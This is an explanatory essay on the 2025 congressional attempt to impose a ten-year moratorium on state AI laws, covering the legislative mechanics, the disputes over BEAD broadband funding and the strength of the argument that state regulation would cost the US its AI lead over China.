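# The 2025 fight in Congress over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the China argument for it

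## The state laws at issue and the ban the House passed

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws to a large tax and spending bill. Supporters called the ban a moratorium and argued that a "patchwork" of fifty different sets of state rules would slow American AI companies in their competition with Chinese ones. In June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money and defended it as necessary to beat China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, and the bill became law without it three days later (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

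The moratorium relied on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress usually preempts state laws by writing a rule of its own. The House proposed no such rule here, so the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the clause, denied in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025) that this was preemption in the traditional sense. Lawyers with less of a stake also found the clause odd. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy, an editor at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that federal moratoriums are rare and have usually covered narrow technologies already under federal regulation, such as commercial drones.

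### How an AI rule came to be in a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024, about a year before the House text (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). His precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from putting new taxes on internet access. Days before the House text appeared, Cruz asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and three other technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period for state AI rules. Altman replied that he was not sure what that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great. Cruz described the 1998 law as a ten-year moratorium, but its first term was three years, according to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan in *Policy analysis*. Zweifel-Keegan also thought the analogy was strained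 because a tax on online sales affects interstate commerce almost by definition, while the development of AI systems is less closely tied to it.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published the moratorium text on 11 May. He attributed the language to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and other members of the House's AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Obernolte told the committee that nobody believed AI should go unregulated, that regulating it was Congress's job, and that "No one wants this to go on for ten years." But nothing in the text would have ended the ban sooner or pushed Congress to act.

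Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because of the vote count in the Senate. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a moratorium in an ordinary bill would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that opponents cannot filibuster a bill under the budget procedure called reconciliation, so a simple majority passes it. Republicans could therefore pass the moratorium in a reconciliation bill without any outside votes.

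In exchange, the Senate restricts what such a bill may contain. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision that is extraneous to the budget. Under the test that mattered most here, a provision fails if its effect on spending or revenue is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary part, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order Limiting the Contents of Reconciliation Legislation* (2025). The presiding officer rules on the objection with the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. If the objection succeeds, only that provision drops out of the bill. Sixty senators can vote to waive the rule. The vice president, when presiding, can also disregard the parliamentarian's advice, though according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) no one had done so in 50 years.

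This explains why the moratorium was placed beside a spending provision. Section 43201 opened with $500 million for the Commerce Department to replace old business systems with commercial AI and strengthen its cybersecurity, and the ban followed as subsection (c). Zweifel-Keegan reconstructed the implied argument that the ban serves the spending because divergent state laws slow the spread of commercial AI, which makes it harder for the government to buy good systems. He expected critics to find this contrived, and they had a point, since the department could have spent the full $500 million without the ban. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said the ban "sounds to me like a policy change" and doubted it would get through (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the ban clearly incompatible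 with the rules of reconciliation. The parliamentarian never had to rule on the House wording, because Cruz replaced it with the broadband condition first.

### What the states had legislated

By spring 2025 the states had passed AI laws that varied widely in how much they required. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), by Senator Maria Cantwell, lists those she thought were at risk. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and opposed the House text. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was the most ambitious. From February 2026 it was to require developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that influence decisions such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. California's 2024 laws dealt with disclosure. One required developers of generative AI to publish information about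 their training data, and another required them to mark AI-generated content and offer a tool for detecting it. (Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill on the safety of the most advanced models.) Utah's law, in force since May 2024, was less demanding. It required certain businesses to tell consumers that they were dealing with generative AI, and all others to do so when asked. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected performers by giving people the right to control commercial use of their voice, real or simulated, as they already could with other parts of their identity.

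States and cities had also passed many narrower laws. Half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, most of them passed within the previous year. Seventeen states let consumers opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of personal data to predict things like someone's health or economic situation. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned the use of algorithms to set rents.

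There was no general federal AI law to take the place of the state laws. By the Center for American Progress's count, Congress passed no AI bills in 2023 and 2024. The next Congress had passed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed the week of the House vote. It requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, posted without the subject's consent. Blocking a state's AI law on hiring, lending, insurance or rents would have left only older general laws, such as those against discrimination and fraud.

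### The text of section 43201(c)

The clause would have barred every state and "political subdivision", including cities and counties, from enforcing the laws it covered, but not from passing them. A legislature could have kept its AI statute on the books, amended it and waited for the ban to lapse, although Cantwell thought few would bother to adopt laws they could not enforce. The ten years would have started at enactment, so if the clause had stayed in the bill that became law on 4 July 2025, the ban would have lasted until July 2035.

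The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" any of three kinds of technology. The bill defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part", so a product with one AI feature would qualify. The broadest term, "automated decision system", included any calculation based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling whose result, such as a score or a recommendation, materially influences or replaces a human decision. Because any one of those methods is enough, a tenant-screening score calculated with decades-old statistics would qualify even if it used no AI.

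A "rule of construction" then listed what the states could still enforce. It protected laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning or procurement in its favour. States could also enforce requirements on AI, on matters such as design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, if federal law imposed the same requirement or if the requirement came from a generally applicable law (one that covers AI and other conduct alike) that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Fees and bonds had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and non-AI systems. The states could also enforce any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty."

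The protection for general laws was less secure than it looks, because the drafters joined the conditions about a law's purpose, requirements and fees with "and". Taken literally, a law had to meet all of them, and an ordinary fraud statute would not, because it was not written to speed up the deployment of AI. Zweifel-Keegan, working from the draft, treated the conditions as separate exemptions. Obernolte described the same result, saying that where consumer protection laws did not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that." This is probably what the sponsors intended. A court might also have held that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exemption, but the text left the question open to litigation.

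The exception for criminal penalties was clearer, but it awkwardly left out civil law, which many states use to regulate deepfakes. Arizona imposes a civil penalty for deceptive deepfakes of candidates near an election, and Montana lets the candidate sue. On Cantwell's reading, the ban would have suspended those laws but let states keep enforcing criminal penalties for the same conduct. She also read the ban as covering lawsuits by private victims. That is less certain because the ban applied to states and their subdivisions, not private plaintiffs, though the inclusion of "civil liability" among the restricted requirements supports her reading.

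The 11 May draft barred enforcement of any state law "regulating" the three kinds of technology. Before the floor vote, the House expanded "regulating" to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", and added the criminal exception. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. On 21 May, the House Rules Committee made a last edit, specifying that the ban covered laws "of that State or a political subdivision thereof". That seems to have left state officials free to enforce federal statutes where Congress has empowered them to. The phrase about interstate commerce may have affected government's own use of AI. Cantwell concluded that states could still apply their rules to systems they built themselves,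 but not to commercial ones they bought.

### A clear case and an unclear one

The moratorium would plainly have blocked Colorado's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by name. The act's purpose is to prevent discrimination, not to ease deployment. It creates a duty of care, a substantive requirement that no federal statute imposes. That duty applies to AI systems but not equally to other ways of making the same decisions. The act is enforced civilly, so the criminal exception would not have protected it. Zweifel-Keegan named it as the kind of law the moratorium seemed designed to stop.

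He was unsure about Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints or face scans. The act does not mention AI and covers even simple fingerprint readers, which suggests that it is a generally applicable law. Yet facial recognition now runs on machine learning, and a consent rule imposes a data-handling requirement on those systems. To save the act, Illinois would have had to show that it treats non-AI systems with "comparable functions" the same way. If no non-AI systems exist for recognising faces, there is nothing to compare, and it is hard to say how a court would have ruled. Broader state privacy laws would probably have survived only in part. Zweifel-Keegan expected their sections on automated decisions to become unenforceable and the rest to stand, provided that courts could separate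 the two. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the moratorium, told The Markup, in *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025), that one could reasonably read the exceptions as letting California continue to enforce its privacy law.

### The House votes

The House gave questions like these little examination before it voted. The Energy and Commerce Committee had held no hearing on the moratorium before it took up the text on 13 May, in a 26-hour session that also covered far larger matters, including Medicaid cuts. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium, calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." His motion failed by 24 votes to 29.

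Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried again a week later by drafting an amendment to strike the moratorium on the House floor. The Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer there, and on 21 May its Democrats moved to allow hers. The motion failed by 4 votes to 8, with every Republican who voted opposing it, and was one of 31 Democratic motions on the bill that the committee rejected (House Rules Committee, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation*, 2025). The committee then sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which barred further amendments, so the full House never voted on the moratorium separately. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, soon said she regretted her vote because of the AI clause.

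## How the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money

The House's plain ban had no obvious budgetary effect of its own, so it was an easy target under the Byrd rule. Conditions on federal grants are safer. When Congress appropriates money for states, the terms it sets can pass as part of the spending if they are a "necessary term or condition" of it, as Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of LawAI put it in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025). According to Covington lawyers in Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), Cruz expected the House wording to fail, so he attached the ban to a grant program to save it.

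The program was Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, awards the money to 56 states and territories, which pass it on to the companies that build the networks. The awards range from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) by Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel.

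### The text of 5 June

The Transparency Coalition reprinted Cruz's first version in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The text added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. A new subsection (q) contained the moratorium. Subsection (p) barred NTIA from legally committing ("obligating") BEAD money to a state that violated the moratorium, and an addition to subsection (g) let the agency withdraw ("deobligate") grants it had already awarded to such a state.

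Cruz kept the ten-year term and the definitions from the House text but changed the exceptions. He dropped the one for criminal penalties and loosened the one for generally applicable laws, which no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems the same way.

The Commerce Committee presented the ban as a condition on broadband funding, which a state could avoid by declining the money. Nicole Alvarez disputed that in the Center for American Progress' *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State* (2025). Subsection (q) provided that "no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof may enforce" its AI laws for ten years. Every state is an eligible entity under the BEAD statute, whether or not it takes a grant, and (q) did not refer to taking one. On her reading, the ban would have bound all states from the day of enactment, and (p) and (g) would only have added penalties for violating it.

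Her reading of the wording was the stronger one, although she accepted that a court might read it more narrowly. If she was right, Cruz had also failed to solve his procedural problem, because placing a freestanding ban beside a grant program does not make it a funding condition. Alvarez doubted that even a genuine funding condition would pass, since its real aim was to change state policy. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, reached a different conclusion on that point.

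### The parliamentarian's approval and the "temporary pause"

MacDonough approved a revised version on 21 June, so the provision would not need 60 votes. The revision called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and reserved $25 million of the new money for master services agreements, contracts that NTIA would negotiate centrally so that states could buy AI infrastructure at a discount. People familiar with the review told Axios that this set-aside had helped it win approval (*AI moratorium rebranded "temporary pause"*, 2025). Democratic staff gave the related explanation that the Congressional Budget Office now attributed a small budgetary effect to individual parts of the section.

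The text Cruz published on 25 June also narrowed subsection (q) to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment. His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as voluntary. "If - and only if -" a state chose to take a share of the new $500 million, it would have to use NTIA's negotiated contracts or find terms at least as good, and stop enforcing its restrictions on AI for ten years.

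Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, wrote that the same bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). An optional program could do that only if every state opted in. Lutnick's department would run the program, so Democrats took his remark as a sign of how he meant to apply the bill.

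### The dispute over the $42.45 billion

By the end of 2024 NTIA had obligated all the original BEAD money to the states, but they could not draw most of it until the agency approved their final plans. Cruz's office based its case on the money already being obligated, while his opponents based theirs on NTIA still holding it.

In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary on the text MacDonough had approved, Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with Cruz about which states the moratorium would bind at first. Subsections (p) and (q) applied to money obligated after enactment. The old money had been obligated before then, so a state would come under the moratorium only by accepting some of the new $500 million.

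Bullock and Arnold thought he was wrong about how much a state that took the new money could lose. The amended subsection (g) let NTIA withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause, and it didn't limit that term to the new funds. A state could take a small share of the $500 million, violate the pause unintentionally, and forfeit its entire BEAD grant. They also saw a risk for states that refused the new money. NTIA could already withdraw a grant for poor performance or waste. If it later restored the money, that would count as a new obligation and make the state subject to the pause.

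The 25 June version of subsection (p) restricted money "obligated for expenditures of" a state "or any other subgrantee", meaning the broadband companies that receive the money from states. No state had yet committed BEAD money to those companies. In her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell concluded that the whole $42.45 billion had yet to be obligated and that the moratorium would apply to it once it was.

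She used Utah as her example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state, which also had a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Suppose that Utah does not want any of the new money:

1. Utah must nevertheless certify in its BEAD reports that it complies with the pause. Bullock and Arnold did not discuss this duty, but on their reading Utah could presumably certify truthfully, because the pause would not yet bind it.
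2. Until it certifies, Cantwell argued, Utah cannot commit any of the $317 million to broadband companies. Bullock and Arnold differ from her here. They took (p) to cover only the new $500 million and any future appropriations, which would leave Utah free to spend its grant.
3. NTIA withdraws the $317 million because Utah is still enforcing its disclosure law. On the LawAI reading the agency could not use that ground against a state that had taken no new money. It would have to find another, such as poor performance.
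4. NTIA offers the money back with the pause attached. Both readings allow this.
5. If Utah refuses, NTIA can give the money to other states, which on Cantwell's account must have accepted the pause.

The LawAI reading fits (q) better, because Cantwell's depends on stretching "obligated" to cover a state's own dealings with its contractors. But a state planning its budget could not have counted on NTIA to agree. Weiner pointed out that Cruz could easily have limited the condition to the new appropriation by citing it, but did not. She added that NTIA imposes new terms when it approves state plans, and its BEAD decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court.

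Even on the narrower reading, the offer was a poor one. If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received about $3.5 million after the $25 million set-aside, and would have had to put $317 million at risk to get it.

MacDonough reopened her review within days. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of 25 June, and Cantwell then told reporters that MacDonough wanted the provision rewritten (The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*). Cruz's office would not discuss the meeting and accused Democrats of trying to "wishcast in public." On 27 June Senate Democrats announced that she had found the provision compliant with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)).

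Cruz's next draft added the cross-reference that Weiner had found missing. In an update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress acknowledged that the draft addressed nearly all its objections about the existing funds. As written, the draft would have let Utah refuse the new funds and keep both its grant and its AI law.

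The gap in subsection (g) remained. NTIA could penalise only a state that had taken new money, but the penalty could still cover all the BEAD money the state had received. Cruz's office did not really deny this. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that on 30 June the office said states risked their BEAD funding only if they took the extra money. Cantwell now argued that Lutnick could force states to take it by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. The text did not expressly give him that power, but every state did need his department's approval. The administration turned to broadband money again in an executive order that December.

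### Who could have enforced the pause

The argument about clawbacks was based on the assumption that the Commerce Department would enforce the ban. Bullock and Arnold thought private companies probably could too. Subsection (q) flatly prohibited states that had taken the money from enforcing their AI laws. It left the Commerce Secretary no discretion, and nothing in the BEAD statute made the loss of funds the only remedy. Courts, including the Supreme Court in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private parties to sue to block state laws.

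A company that expected a state to sue could have cited the pause in asking a federal court to declare the state's law unenforceable, and a company that had already been sued could have raised the pause as a defence and asked the judge to dismiss the case. A state could therefore have been unable to enforce its law even if the Commerce Department had no interest in punishing the state.

This raised a second Byrd rule problem. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws can be a term of a grant, because the state makes the promise in return for the money. Arnold and Bullock argued that a company's right to sue cannot be such a term, because the company is not a party to the grant and its lawsuit has nothing to do with how the money is spent. Cruz could have fixed this by adding a sentence that made denial or withdrawal of the new funds the only remedy, but he never did, and MacDonough does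 not appear to have ruled on the point.

### The Blackburn–Cruz text

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium largely because of its possible effect on laws protecting children and performers, including her state's ELVIS Act. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, which kept the link to the $500 million and cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also changed the "and" between the main exceptions to "or". Under the earlier wording, which dated from the House version, an ordinary fraud statute might have survived only if it also promoted AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and Cruz withdrew the amendment on 1 July.

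The main concession was a list. States could go on enforcing generally applicable laws, "such as" those on:

- unfair or deceptive practices
- child online safety
- child sexual abuse material
- rights of publicity
- the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness

The sentence also covered common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. But it required any law it covered to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, so as to "reasonably effectuate" the law's broader purposes.

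Supporters saw the list as a clarification. According to the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, general laws were already exempt and the compromise "simply adds a few specific mentions". Opponents focused on the burden test. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the test made the exemptions "meaningless".

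The burden test might have applied only to common law, the last item before it, or to everything on the list. Arnold and Bullock favoured the wider reading in a second commentary also titled *The AI Moratorium* (2025), because a comma separated the test from the items and because common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI. On that reading, the text would have failed to protect the ELVIS Act, the law that Blackburn most wanted to save, since in their view nearly all of the Act's burden would fall on AI companies.

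Cantwell made the same case about other statutes in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect Kids*. Her argument is stronger for child-safety laws aimed at algorithms than for old robocall laws, such as one that Arkansas passed in 1981. She expected the pause to block the robocall laws because they treat automatic diallers differently from human callers. But a machine that works through a list of numbers does not obviously produce a "score, classification, or recommendation", so it may not count as an automated decision system.

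New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, bars social media companies from giving under-18s "addictive feeds" without parental consent. Under Section 1500 of the state's business law, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device, with some exceptions. A platform could plausibly call software that does this by machine learning an automated decision system, because it issues recommendations in place of a human choice. Since the act restricts that software, the pause would cover the act unless an exemption applied.

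New York would have cited the words "child online safety" in the exemption. The platform would have replied that the act puts its whole burden on ranking algorithms and none on feeds that ignore who the user is, which is close to what "disproportionate" means. New York could have answered that no lighter rule would protect children from addictive feeds. That is a good argument that the burden is not undue, but the exemption also required that it not be disproportionate. If New York had taken the new broadband money, the first platform it sued under the act could have asked a judge to decide the question.

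## The claim that state laws would lose the AI race to China

Cruz rewrote the moratorium several times, but his main reason for it stayed the same. His opening statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 8 May, gives the outline, and he filled it in over the following weeks. The argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains lasting power. The winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily," Cruz said in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.
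2. Fifty sets of state rules raise costs and push the work elsewhere. On CNBC on 5 June he said a patchwork would "drive AI development out of America to other countries", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.
3. The damage would be large enough to decide the race. In late June he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium was voting "essentially to surrender the race for AI to China."
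4. The 1990s show the remedy. Washington regulated the early internet lightly, Europe regulated it heavily, and the big technology companies grew up in America.

Few people in Congress disputed the first premise. Cantwell told the hearing that she was "all for winning". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested that a lead would last because countries that build on one supplier's technology tend to stay with it, as many did with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. After the Senate vote, Cruz warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance and control. The disagreement was over whether state laws had much to do with who won.

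### The supporters

Tuquero also reported Obernolte's remark that letting the states build up their own AI laws was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fifty states "hyper-regulating" AI would have national security implications. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

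Cruz's staff collected further endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. They came from the US Chamber of Commerce, associations of manufacturers, retailers and electronics companies, the conservative groups Americans for Prosperity and Club for Growth, and the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby. China was not everyone's main concern. The Chamber stressed small businesses that cannot afford to keep up with conflicting rules, and the retailers wanted to give Congress time to write national standards.

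Thierer made the most developed case, in testimony to a House subcommittee in May. His "learning period" would hold off new AI mandates while the technology and its market matured. He asked the members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room who has an idea for an algorithm, then discovers hundreds of differing definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He thought a pause would leave few harms uncovered, because laws on deception, discrimination and defective products already apply to AI. He could also cite two Democratic governors. Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI Act, endorsed a federal moratorium.

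Thierer's reassurance about existing law depended on the exemption for generally applicable laws. The House had drafted that exemption so badly that it might have protected very few of them. His worry about the start-up is harder to dismiss, but it mainly concerns small companies. It takes further argument to show that their legal bills would make the US lose the AI race to China.

### What the internet precedent supports

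Cruz told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed virtually all of the difference to technology and shale gas. Shale gas production did not depend on internet policy, so even by his account, light internet regulation explains only part of the gap.

Regulation may explain less of Europe's lag than that. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the legal scholar Bradford (2024) argues against treating regulation and innovation as alternatives. In a summary for ProMarket, Bradford attributes the lag to other causes. European companies find it harder to grow across the continent and to raise capital, and they face different bankruptcy, immigration and labour laws. Smith made a similar point at Cruz's own hearing, saying that America's greatest advantage in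 fifty years of digital technology had been attracting the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital.

The 1998 tax moratorium is a closer precedent because it did restrain the states, but it was much narrower, covering only taxes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, states that already taxed internet access could keep doing so, whereas Cruz's text would have suspended AI laws already in force. Congress also extended the 1998 moratorium eight times and then made it permanent, which gives reason to doubt the promise of a "temporary pause". Thierer's other precedent, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, restricted a federal regulator, not the states.

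Cruz also planned a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, which would let companies seek relief from existing rules, and he presented it as a return to the Clinton years. Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, pointed out that the internet never had a sandbox. The policy in the 1990s was to avoid early regulation, encourage companies to regulate themselves and shield them from some liability. That is a precedent for light regulation, but it can't be used to estimate what a disclosure law in Utah would cost.

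### A thousand bills and a handful of mandates

Supporters of preemption relied heavily on the number of pending AI bills. Thierer and Kevin Frazier argued in Lawfare in May 2025 that about 1,000 such bills, most of them in the states, threatened America's ability to compete with China. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 1,000 state bills that year. But Tuquero reported that by June, 28 states and the US Virgin Islands had adopted only about 75 measures.

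Most of the bills had little to do with companies that build AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) breaks down the Conference's list of 1,033 bills. Health accounted for 13.3 percent, government's own use of AI for 12.5 percent, and private-sector use for 10.5 percent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reviewed the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He judged that about 40 percent were not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirement on developers. He would have been surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for the most advanced models. About four in five state bills fail, so on his figures perhaps eight of the 40 would become law.

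The enacted laws fit that pattern. In July 2025, soon after the Senate vote, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* listed 16 new laws that affected private companies directly or indirectly. Seven dealt at least partly with how government uses AI. Montana's "right to compute" law protected developers. Several others covered chatbots or the use of AI in health care.

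*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a fuller count by the consultancy MultiState, shows that states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills by late November. Sixty-five of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, and only 26 put duties on private developers or users of AI. MultiState classed just four as broad mandates on developers. California enacted three of those after the Senate vote. The fourth, a Texas law with a Republican sponsor, bans building AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. It was the only broad mandate on developers that states had adopted in 2025 by the time senators voted.

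These counts show that the industry was not about to face a thousand new laws, but they don't measure the burden of the few important ones. A single California statute can matter more than fifty deepfake laws, and a rule about use can force a developer to redesign the underlying model, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* argues. Altman's complaint at the hearing was partly about future laws, since dozens of bills were pending in many states and he understood that several could pass.

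The claim that companies would leave the country is weaker. State AI laws generally apply to companies that do business in the state, wherever their engineers work, so a developer that moved to Canada would still have to follow California's rules to serve Californians. Michael Intrator, who runs the data-centre company CoreWeave, raised a more concrete worry at the hearing, that a company might build an expensive data centre in a state whose rules then prevented it from using the site fully. The company could avoid that by building in a different state.

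### What happened when states regulated the largest developers

Since the vote, three states have passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI models. California acted first, in 2025, and New York followed. Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires annual audits by an independent third party.

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival AI bills in Illinois, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). By May, both had endorsed the bill that became law, WIRED reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic said the bill would set a baseline for every leading developer. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, opposed it.

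Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws are a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork" and stresses the audits. Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share their main requirements but differ in some details. A developer can probably satisfy all three by following the strictest.

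Two of the leading developers asked for a state rule, which is some evidence against the prediction that state rules would cripple American companies. It is not conclusive, because large companies can absorb costs that would hurt a smaller rival, and may even gain from them. Cruz's one-page summary of his bill quoted Vice President JD Vance on this danger.

In its summary, the Senate Commerce Committee also objected that no one state should be able to write the AI rules for everyone else. That is roughly what happens if developers everywhere follow the strictest state's rules. But this objection is about who gets to decide, and it is in tension with the patchwork argument, which depends on the states disagreeing.

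### How much a safety law could cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to quantify the third premise. He considered laws like those of California and New York, which require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find.

He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already do such testing, at $5 million and $15 million. From these he assumed that the same work would cost a company such as OpenAI $25 million. Training its next major model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the requirements he expected next, such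 as outside audits.

Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, and he equated that lead with one to two years. If each training run costs 2 percent more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times the size of China's biggest, instead of 10 times. If computing power grows exponentially, that would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

All of these inputs are rough, and some come from private conversations, but the result would hold even if they were off by a good deal. If the laws added 10 percent, the lead would still be about ninefold. A rule that delayed releases for months would change the result. Cruz asked about that kind of rule at the hearing, when he invited the witnesses to condemn a European-style "prior approval" process. Altman said it would be disastrous, and the others broadly agreed. Cruz later told Fox that the four had also condemned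 heavy-handed regulation at the state level. Smith had warned against state preapproval, but the laws in Alexander's estimate do not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

Other policies affect America's lead over China far more than state AI laws do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without chip smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, it could fall to about 2. Alexander complains that some of the people who cite the race to attack safety laws, including Sacks, also want looser chip controls. The executives at Cruz's hearing spent more time on electricity, permits and data centres than on state law. Altman said that if the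 country got infrastructure wrong, nothing else would help.

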